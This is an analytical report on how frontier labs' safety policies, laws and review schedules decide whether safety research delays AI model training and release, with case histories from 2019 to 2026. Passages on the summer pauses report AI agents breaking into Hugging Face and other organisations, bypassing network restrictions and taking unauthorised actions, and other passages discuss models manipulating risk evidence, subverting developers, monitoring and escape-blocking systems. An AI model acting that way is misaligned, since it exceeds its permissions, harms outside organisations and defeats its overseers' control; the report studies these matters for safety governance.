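Until February 2026, Anthropic had a stricter rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had measures to keep the risk at an acceptable level. Each capability threshold required a set of protections. For instance, when a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, Anthropic had to write a case that identified the main risks from a misaligned model and explained how it had reduced them.

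Even then, Anthropic had some flexibility. In 2024 it finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were improving their methods for drawing out the model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. By February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

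Version 3.0, which took effect that month, ended Anthropic's pledge to pause even if other companies did not. Kaplan defended the change as a way for Anthropic to stay at the frontier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version, from July, describes a collective action problem in which the least careful developers would set the pace if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

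The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company says it cannot commit on its own to the industry-wide list. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not weaken any existing protections. For models at the CB-1 level of help with chemical and biological weapons, the company still plans to keep its filters, its access controls and its programme of attacks on its own safeguards. Since its newest models are at that level, these protections remain a condition of release in practice.

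#### The research threshold

The most important threshold for automated research now depends on measurement. Anthropic will consider that its models have crossed it if they could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and AI's own contribution plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

Doubling here means as much progress in one year as the earlier pace would have produced in two. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, that year's gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9). The earlier pace is the fastest Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

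In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which comes close to this definition, although METR used a different baseline. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that month that Anthropic had activated part of its policy. The report is weak evidence because the Swedish site was summarising the headline and opening lines of a Financial Times article, and the research threshold is only one possible reason for the activation.

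Crossing the threshold would not require Anthropic to stop training. Its own plan is to carry out ambitious security projects, log its AI development comprehensively, assess alignment and publish reports with outside review. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding. They call for a strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals, and for security that should withstand most operations by the leading state hackers, roughly the fourth level on a scale from the research institute RAND.

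Anthropic also warns that at this stage AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, in which case assessors should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Human-directed research could be an advantage here. A lab whose people judge the results would have less to prove about their trustworthiness than a lab that had automated its safety research, though its people would still rely on AI tools.

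#### Risk Reports and the roadmap

Anthropic used to ask whether particular protections were in place. It now publishes Risk Reports in which it argues that the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case and builds on a series of claims, such as that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Anthropic supports the second claim partly with experiments in which it deliberately trained models in adversarial ways. The report also covers the review of a model before internal deployment and includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Claude's review does not make the process automated, provided that people decide what to do with it.

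A cautious reader could find the evidence too weak and still have no way to stop a model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in choosing the company's board, can request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. These powers let it examine a decision but not block it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls flexibility the new policy's basic design principle and says Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

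The policy's other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades itself on them in public but does not treat them as hard commitments. One goal, set in February, was to find ways round its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to report such weaknesses through its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic met the goal on 6 October, ahead of its 1 January 2027 deadline, using an automated system that it compared with bounties run between April and September, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Automation probably helped Anthropic finish early, but it is unclear whether the company would have delayed any model if it had missed the deadline.

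#### New conditions for training

Anthropic clarified in April, after readers asked, that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. In November it used that freedom to delay training its next models until it meets higher safety and security standards. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. According to Mathur, it has also begun to assess major new algorithms before using them in training, looking at their safety and at how easily people could monitor the models that use them.

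The condition for algorithms could be more sensitive to the speed of safety research than most others. An algorithm that makes training much more efficient is valuable as soon as a lab can use it, but it may raise safety questions for which no test exists yet. If people needed an extra month to design the test, the lab would train without the algorithm for that month, even if no model were delayed.

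### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model work on its successors, but only if the model advances the frontier, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Safety and security work is exempt. The rule is a trial, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in an essay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

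This gate requires no evidence. Unless another rule prevents it, the model can start work on its successor on the fifteenth day, even if no safety study is finished. The gate would delay a lab by 14 days whether its safety research is slow or fast.

The wait may reduce the competitive disadvantage of keeping people in charge of safety research. Safety researchers get two weeks with the new model before capabilities teams can use it for their research, so a human-directed study that fits into that time adds no further delay. Many more studies would fit into 60 or 90 days. If every lab had to observe such a wait, as Amodei proposes, automated safety research would offer less of an advantage.

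Anthropic still has to decide which models advance the frontier and what counts as safety work. For example, cleaning up training tasks that reward cheating makes a model both safer and more capable, and a broad reading of the exemption would allow much of this work to continue.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

All three safety policies in an early edition of METR's comparison set conditions under which the developer would halt development or deployment if its protections were insufficient. The other large labs' frameworks have since taken different forms.

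Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further protections, and alert thresholds that a model reaches earlier. When a model reaches an alert threshold, one of Google's governance bodies, such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, reviews and approves a response plan. Since September 2025 DeepMind has also called for a review of a safety case before it launches a model that has reached a critical level, and before large-scale internal use if that level is for AI research. The reviewers all work for Google, so they decide how much slow safety research can delay a model's launch or internal use.

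Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 sorted models by whether they would let someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Meta promised not to release a high-risk model, and to stop developing a critical-risk one, until it had reduced the danger. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Meta has since weakened or dropped its pledge to pause, so the 2025 text is a poor guide to what Meta would do now.

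xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 relied on numerical limits. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on subjects such as biological weapons. On MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, it had to lie less than half the time. A lab can run tests like these quickly and without much new research, so they would seldom delay a model. They are also easy to pass. A model that lied in 45 per cent of cases would have met the standard for honesty.

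### When a rival moves first

Several labs allow themselves to relax a requirement when a competitor has not met it. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

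Anthropic said it would not stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Anthropic's safety policy also includes an appendix of commitments that the company will keep when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Competition can also strengthen its protections, since Anthropic promises to match a rival's if they are more effective and cost about the same.

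These clauses limit the commercial damage a gate can do. A delay hurts a company most when a rival is already selling an equally good model, which is when Anthropic's exception allows it to continue. The limit is loose because a company must choose to use its exception and may prefer to wait. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September even though Anthropic had just released a very strong model. It isn't clear that OpenAI's exception would have applied, because the problem was that GPT-6.1 fell short on honesty and on staying within its instructions, not that Anthropic lacked safeguards.

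### What the law requires before release

Most legal duties before release require a lab to assess risks, document them and report them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it. The state can fine a company that fails to publish these but cannot order it to hold the model back. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar reporting duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

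The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. Labs that sign the accompanying code of practice generally send the European Commission's AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Labs do not need the Commission's approval before release, so what they wait for is the completion of their own report.

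These duties are unlikely to cause much delay beyond what the labs' own rules already cause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the California and EU rules, but its internal practices under the Preparedness Framework go beyond what the law currently requires. Anthropic also keeps its compliance document for California's law separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that a company can give the authorities one document and work from another, and he suspects a determined lab could game compulsory reports without much difficulty.

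Amodei's proposed legislation would let American regulators block a frontier model's release, training run or internal deployment if they found the risk unacceptable, a power they now lack. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. A lab could then no longer get past a safety requirement by changing its own policy, and the time its safety research took would matter more.

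### Gating and parallel safety work

The table sorts safety work by whether the labs' rules at the end of 2026 require it before a lab trains, uses or releases a model. Some work can change category. For example, interpretability research seldom delays a model, but Anthropic wants to use it in its alignment assessments. A lab that came to depend on an interpretability method for its assessments would have to wait until the method worked.

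| Safety work | What waits for it | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests that determine a model's level | Release; at OpenAI also development, if it cannot rule out the Critical level | Gating |
| Safeguards against misuse | Release of models above a capability threshold | Gating |
| Security of research systems and model weights | Training and evaluations at OpenAI; Anthropic's next pretraining run | Gating |
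| Monitoring of agents that use tools | Reinforcement learning, evaluations and internal use at OpenAI | Gating |
| Alignment evidence and safety cases for training | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs | Gating |
| Alignment assessment of a trained model | Internal deployment and release | Gating |
| Safety assessment of major new algorithms | Use of the algorithm in training at Anthropic | Gating |
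| Risk Reports | Usually nothing, since Anthropic covers several models in one report | Mostly parallel |
| Additional, informational capability tests | Probably nothing | Parallel |
| Goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap | Nothing, though Anthropic grades itself publicly | Parallel |
| Most interpretability research | Nothing, unless an alignment assessment depends on it | Parallel |
| Long-term research on supervising more capable systems | Nothing | Parallel |

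## When does slow safety research delay a release, and when does it run alongside?

Slow safety research delays a release only if the lab requires the results first and the research finishes after everything else the release needs. Otherwise it runs alongside the other work and does not change the release date.

### The critical path

Project planners work out which tasks will delay a project with the critical path method, which Morgan Walker of the chemical company DuPont and James Kelley of the computer maker Remington Rand developed in the late 1950s. A planner lists the tasks, estimates how long each will take, and notes which have to finish before others can start. The longest chain of dependent tasks is the critical path, and each day a task on it overruns delays the whole project by a day. A task off the path has slack, which is how much longer it can take before it delays the project.

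For a model release, it is enough to compare the gating safety work with all the other work, such as training and product engineering. The lab can release the model once both have finished, so the delay that safety work causes is:

delay = max(0, finish of gating safety work − finish of all other work)

The formula includes the zero because finishing safety work early does not bring the release forward. It has no term for parallel safety research.

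The same calculation applies at each gate, including those before training and internal use. A delay during training is harder to make up later because product engineers and safety testers both need the finished model. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after an agent bypassed its network restrictions, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Work that depended on those training runs also had to wait.

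### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical lab will finish all its other work on a new model at the end of week 10. Its safety team gets a usable version at the end of week 2 and then needs seven weeks: two to run the tests, three to fix the problems they reveal, and two for people to review the results. The safety work ends in week 9, so it could take a week longer without delaying the release.

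If the reviewers take four weeks instead of two, the safety work ends in week 11 and the release slips by only one week, because the schedule had a week of slack.

If AI tools let the lab finish its other work in five weeks while the safety work takes as long as before, the release waits four weeks for the safety work with the short review and six with the long one. Once the safety work takes longer than everything else, each extra week of human work delays the release by a week.

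Faster engineering also saves the lab very little time. The release moves from week 10 to week 9 with the short review and stays in week 11 with the long one. The safety work now determines the release date, so the lab can release sooner only by speeding up that work.

AI can also speed up tests and fixes while people stay in charge. Suppose it cuts the time for them from five weeks to two and a half, and the human review takes as long as before.

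| Schedule | Other work ends | Safety work ends (2-week review) | Delay | Safety work ends (4-week review) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Week 10 | Week 9 | None | Week 11 | 1 week |
| AI halves the other work | Week 5 | Week 9 | 4 weeks | Week 11 | 6 weeks |
| AI also halves tests and fixes | Week 5 | Week 6.5 | 1.5 weeks | Week 8.5 | 3.5 weeks |

Human direction causes only part of these delays, because a rival with automated review would still have to test and fix its model. In the last row, a rival whose AI reviewed the results instantly would finish its safety work in week 4.5 and release in week 5, when its other work ended. It would release a week and a half before the lab with the two-week review.

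The example assumes that the safety team always gets its usable version in week 2. If faster training delivered it a week earlier, the delays in the last two rows would each shrink by a week, but the longer review would still delay the release two weeks more than the shorter one.

Programmers call this pattern Amdahl's law: the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. If two of the seven weeks of safety work have to be done by people, even infinitely fast AI could make that work only 3.5 times as fast. If people have to do four weeks out of nine, the limit is 2.25 times.

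Anthropic has met the same limit in its own engineering, where staff now generate code faster than people can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude therefore also reviews every proposed change before it goes into the codebase. Anthropic estimated in *When AI builds itself* that this automated check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so it can replace only part of human review.

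It is hard to say how tightly human work limits output. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a ceiling. One reader of his post put that ceiling at twice the original output, assuming other work had filled half of an engineer's time. Yet Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Either AI has also sped up the other work, or much of the extra code is for jobs engineers would once have skipped. Kwa noted that some of his METR colleagues disagree with his model.

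### When a model fails its tests

The schedule above assumes that the safety team fixes everything in one go. A model may instead fail its final review and go back for repair, new tests and another review. Call the probability that a round fails *p*, and the length of a repair round *L* weeks. With probability *p*, the lab spends *L* weeks on repairs and is then back where it started, facing the same expected extra time *E*:

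E = p(L + E), which gives E = pL / (1 − p)

If three rounds in ten fail and a repair round takes four weeks, the expected delay is 0.3 × 4 / 0.7, or about 1.7 weeks. Few releases would slip by close to that average. About 70 per cent would pass at once with no delay, 21 per cent would slip by four weeks, about 6 per cent by eight weeks, and nearly 3 per cent by at least 12 weeks.

On the original schedule with the two-week review, the spare week covers some of the first repair round, so the average delay is about 1.4 weeks. Subtracting the spare week from the 1.7 weeks of added safety work would give only 0.7 weeks, which is too low because a spare week left unused when one model passes at once doesn't shorten the delay when another fails.

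Slow review also adds more delay when the model can fail. If two of the four weeks in a repair round are human review, doubling the review time lengthens the round to six weeks and also lengthens the original safety work. The average delay then rises from 1.4 weeks to 3.6, an increase of about 2.2 weeks, compared with an increase of one week when the model always passes the first time.

A slower lab might still lose less time if its care reduced the number of failures. If each repair round took six weeks but only two in ten failed, the expected extra time would be 1.5 weeks, slightly less than with four-week rounds and a failure rate of three in ten. But careful reviewers may find more faults, which would raise the failure rate and delay the model for a good reason. When failures are common, the failure rate affects the delay more than the length of each round does. At a failure rate of 80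 per cent, four-week rounds add 16 weeks on average.

The formula assumes that rounds are independent, so a model that has just failed is as likely to fail again as a new one is to fail. This is probably wrong. A team that has found the cause of a failure may be nearly certain to pass next time, but a second failure may mean that the problem lies deep in the model's training and quick fixes won't solve it. If 30 per cent of models failed at first but each later round failed 60 per cent of the time, the expected extra time would rise from 1.7 weeks to three.

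OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a repair round that year on a model trained to work on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment, monitored its whole course of action, and gave users more control over the model. In such cases, *L* is hard to predict because the team has to invent a test before it can tell whether its repair worked.

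Extra rounds of safety work can also begin without a clear failure. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. He said it had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review. Answering such a request would take a few days if the data already existed, but if researchers had to run a new study, it could delay a release as much as a failed test would.

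### Ways to regain slack

A lab can recover slack without speeding up its reviewers, for example by building safeguards before a model needs them. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news brief, that in December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could pose a High risk. It was already training models to respond safely to harmful requests and layering its protections. If ready-made safeguards cut the fixes in the example from three weeks to one, the longest delay in the table would fall from six weeks to four. However, the lab has to guess which protections it will need, and it pays for them even if the model turns out less dangerous than feared.

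A lab can also start testing earlier, on checkpoints. If the safety team in the example began at the start of the project instead of in week 2, even the four-week review would finish in week 9, and the original schedule would not slip.

Early access matters most for long human reviews. Under agreements OpenAI signed in November, outside assessors can work with model checkpoints and monitoring systems, and METR will assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, ITPro reported. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A four-month review that began when training ended would cause a very long delay if release depended on it. OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases, which suggests that no release will wait for them.

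Testing checkpoints cannot answer every question in advance. Apollo plans to test whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, which it can do during or soon after a run. It also plans to test whether models have attempted subversion during internal use, which it can do only after staff have used them. A model may also change between the checkpoint and the end of training, so the lab has to repeat at least some of its tests. OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before a reinforcement learning run continues would also move the deadline for that work earlier, which would use up some of the time that early testing saves.

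A lab can also release a model to fewer users first. After its repairs, OpenAI restored only limited access to its long-running model. In the example, a lab might decide that close monitoring of a few trusted customers could stand in for the fixes. Tests and a two-week review would then end in week 6, and those customers would get the model three weeks before everyone else. The lab would earn some revenue sooner, but its reviewers would have to review the model again after the fixes.

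Finally, a lab can slow the other work. Amodei describes pacing as making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and he does not mean that training should stop. In the formula, finishing the other work later removes the delay, but the customer gets the model no sooner. This helps a lab's position only if its rivals slow down too. Moving engineers to safety work, as Anthropic did in 2026, shifts both finish dates.

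### How much AI speeds up capability research

How much time labs still have for safety research before it delays a release depends largely on how fast their other work is going. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Code per engineer rose eightfold, but Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the number of lines and not their quality. In March, 130 people in its research teams estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with working without AI. The median estimate was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

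Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Choosing what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction in an investigation, then showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the model's choice or the researcher's was better. The best model won 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone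 wrong, the test does not show that Claude generally has better judgement than its researchers. Anthropic thinks people still have an advantage in choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. A lab with human-directed safety research would keep those tasks for people, so AI would save it the least time there.

These measures describe single tasks, but a schedule depends on the pace of the work as a whole. The best evidence on overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. METR worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and it also interviewed staff. Its main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines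 results from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was less certain in its overall judgement and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. On these central estimates, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is less than double but close enough that a doubling is plausible.

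Estimates of the speed-up rose quickly in the autumn. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 times or more in September, and its card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. The rise therefore reflects both more data and faster progress.

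METR's readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in harder work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

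Others think Anthropic has already passed the research threshold in its safety policy. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its study, reached that view in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* after reading METR's public report. Anthropic had said in its share filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

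Cotra also calculated how much faster capability researchers must work for overall progress to double. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast. Improving them takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the lab has no extra computing power for experiments, doubling the rate of improvement takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Since the easiest discoveries run out sooner at a faster pace, she estimated that researchers would currently have to work perhaps ten times as fast, with a lot of uncertainty.

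Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal polls, estimating that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

If Cotra is roughly right, capability researchers would do ten days' work in one while people reviewing safety results worked at their old speed. The release schedule would shrink less than tenfold, because experiments and training runs still take time on the computing cluster. The example, which halves the other work, is closer to what METR found.

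People still directed this faster capability research. METR's interviewees said that AI mostly assisted researchers and did not yet make the main contributions itself. Research can therefore speed up a lot while people direct it, and safety research might gain as much from the same tools, except where it depends on someone taking time to judge a result.

### How much slack is left

If the pace of progress doubled, a lab could keep its old release schedule and make each model a bigger advance, rather than release models twice as often. Its safety team would have as many weeks as before, but each model would probably have more new abilities to test.

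Anthropic seems to be finishing models quickly as well. Three unreleased models that METR studied completed training in July, between August and September, and between September and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. At that rate, the same reviewers might still be busy with one model when the next arrives. The critical path calculation misses this overlap if it treats each model separately.

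Suppose a model arrives every five weeks, and three reviews in ten fail and have to be repeated. Each model then needs about 1.4 reviews on average. A team that takes two weeks over a review would spend 2.9 weeks on each model and could keep up. A team that takes four weeks would need 5.7 weeks per model and would fall further behind each time. The lab would then have to review fewer models, wait longer with each one, or add a second team to work in parallel, which is possible only if it can find enough people able to judge the results. Not every training run leads to a release, which would ease the pressure, and Anthropic's 14-day wait gives reviewers some time before a new frontier model starts work on its successor.

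Outsiders know less about OpenAI's pace, since METR's study covered only Anthropic. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. It has also published its models' perplexity over time, a measure of how well they predict the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders cannot verify the perplexity figures, which come from OpenAI's own code.

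OpenAI nevertheless wants the industry to use perplexity, along with other evaluations, to decide where to put new gates. On 30 November it proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they build models beyond agreed capability levels, as A News reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). As progress sped up, developers would reach these gates sooner, and safety researchers would have less time to prepare for each one.

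For the first level, OpenAI suggested asking whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, which it has found gets harder as models become more capable. Labs can now study better monitoring methods for as long as they like without delaying a model, unless a particular safety case depends on them. Under OpenAI's proposal, a lab that did this research slowly would have to wait for the results before building its next, more capable model.

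## Have safety results actually held back frontier models?

Safety concerns held back frontier models repeatedly in 2026, at every stage from pretraining to general release. Most delays of known length lasted between 11 days and about six weeks. In earlier years, labs more often fit safety work to the release date, although both OpenAI and Anthropic made exceptions.

### Before 2026

In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages over about nine months because it feared people would misuse the model. OpenAI also spent roughly six months testing and aligning GPT-4 before launching it in March 2023.

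Testing periods shrank as competition grew. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its main dangerous-capability tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. One person told the newspaper that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

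In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models, down from several months in the past. Some o3 testers had less than a week. A person who had worked on GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Former staff also complained that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then released a different version. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were basically identical to the final models, and that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient.

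These reports weaken the argument that slow safety research must delay a model, because a lab in a hurry can cut the research short and release on time. Automation may allow a thorough test in a few days, as OpenAI suggested. But if the GPT-4 tester was right, some discoveries take people weeks of experimenting, and a lab that allows only a few days will miss them.

A lab can also publish its safety findings after it releases a model. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, in March 2025 and published the first safety report on it about three weeks later. Google may have finished its tests before the release, but outsiders could not judge them until people were already using the model.

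Anthropic is the best-known early exception. It finished training the first version of Claude in summer 2022, when it had about 50 employees, and Amodei chose to continue safety testing instead of releasing it. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that he also wanted to avoid starting a race to build more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, which started the race anyway. Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023. No written rule had required it to wait, since it published its first safety policy later that year.

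A shorter delay followed in February 2025, this time under a company policy. Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying to release their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Amodei told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which drew on reporting by Bloomberg. Under the policy, a worse result would have meant stronger protections, a deliberately weakened model or a longer wait.

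Anthropic had already started strengthening its safeguards for the next level of risk. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This preparation probably explains why outsiders noticed no delay from the stricter safeguards.

In July 2025 Altman also delayed OpenAI's new open-weight model to allow more safety tests, pointing out that a lab cannot take weights back once people have downloaded them. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, less than four weeks later.

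### Limited access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave only a limited group of organisations access. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and the restriction gave defenders time to repair their systems before similar models spread. Anthropic kept selling its other models. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, alongside the restricted Mythos 5.

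Most customers therefore waited about two months for a model of this class, but Anthropic's research teams were already using Mythos Preview in March. Limiting outside access can reduce a lab's sales, but it doesn't necessarily slow work on the next model.

### The summer pauses

The next delays followed a series of break-ins by the labs' own models, listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic announced that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed on 5 August that a faulty setup during a security test had let its Muse model reach the internet and hack another company.

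#### OpenAI

OpenAI's first step, immediately after the Hugging Face incident, was to stop using frontier models in any research run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its training environments, tested them by attacking them, and extended its monitoring. It announced this on 18 August, apparently after the pause had ended, and wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Customers could still use GPT-5.6 Sol.

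The disruption lasted longer than two weeks. On 18 August, many jobs involving the unreleased Astra model were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. The hold on the large run lasted a little over five weeks if it began when OpenAI announced the break-in, or ten days if it began with the August announcement.

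#### Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed its own pause at the end of August, saying it had stopped some training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model had kept believing it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was connected to the live internet.

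The pause covered the riskier reinforcement learning environments, so other training could continue. Anthropic used the time to build a system that blocks apparent escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. It launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, a day after disclosing the pause, and Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

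#### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while downplaying the need for the whole industry to slow down. It is unclear how long the delay lasted or whether the August break-in caused it.

### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI's tests of the model triggered a separate rule. The delay began on 7 August, when OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity and was pausing some internal work on the model. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release.

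By 1 September, further tests had convinced OpenAI that Astra did meet the Critical definition. One test used 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Astra found and exploited two others that nobody had known about. In an expert-led assessment, it built a chain of exploits that could break out of a browser and run commands on the computer when someone opened a file.

OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the model's protections. Astra eventually refused 91.5 per cent of harmful requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

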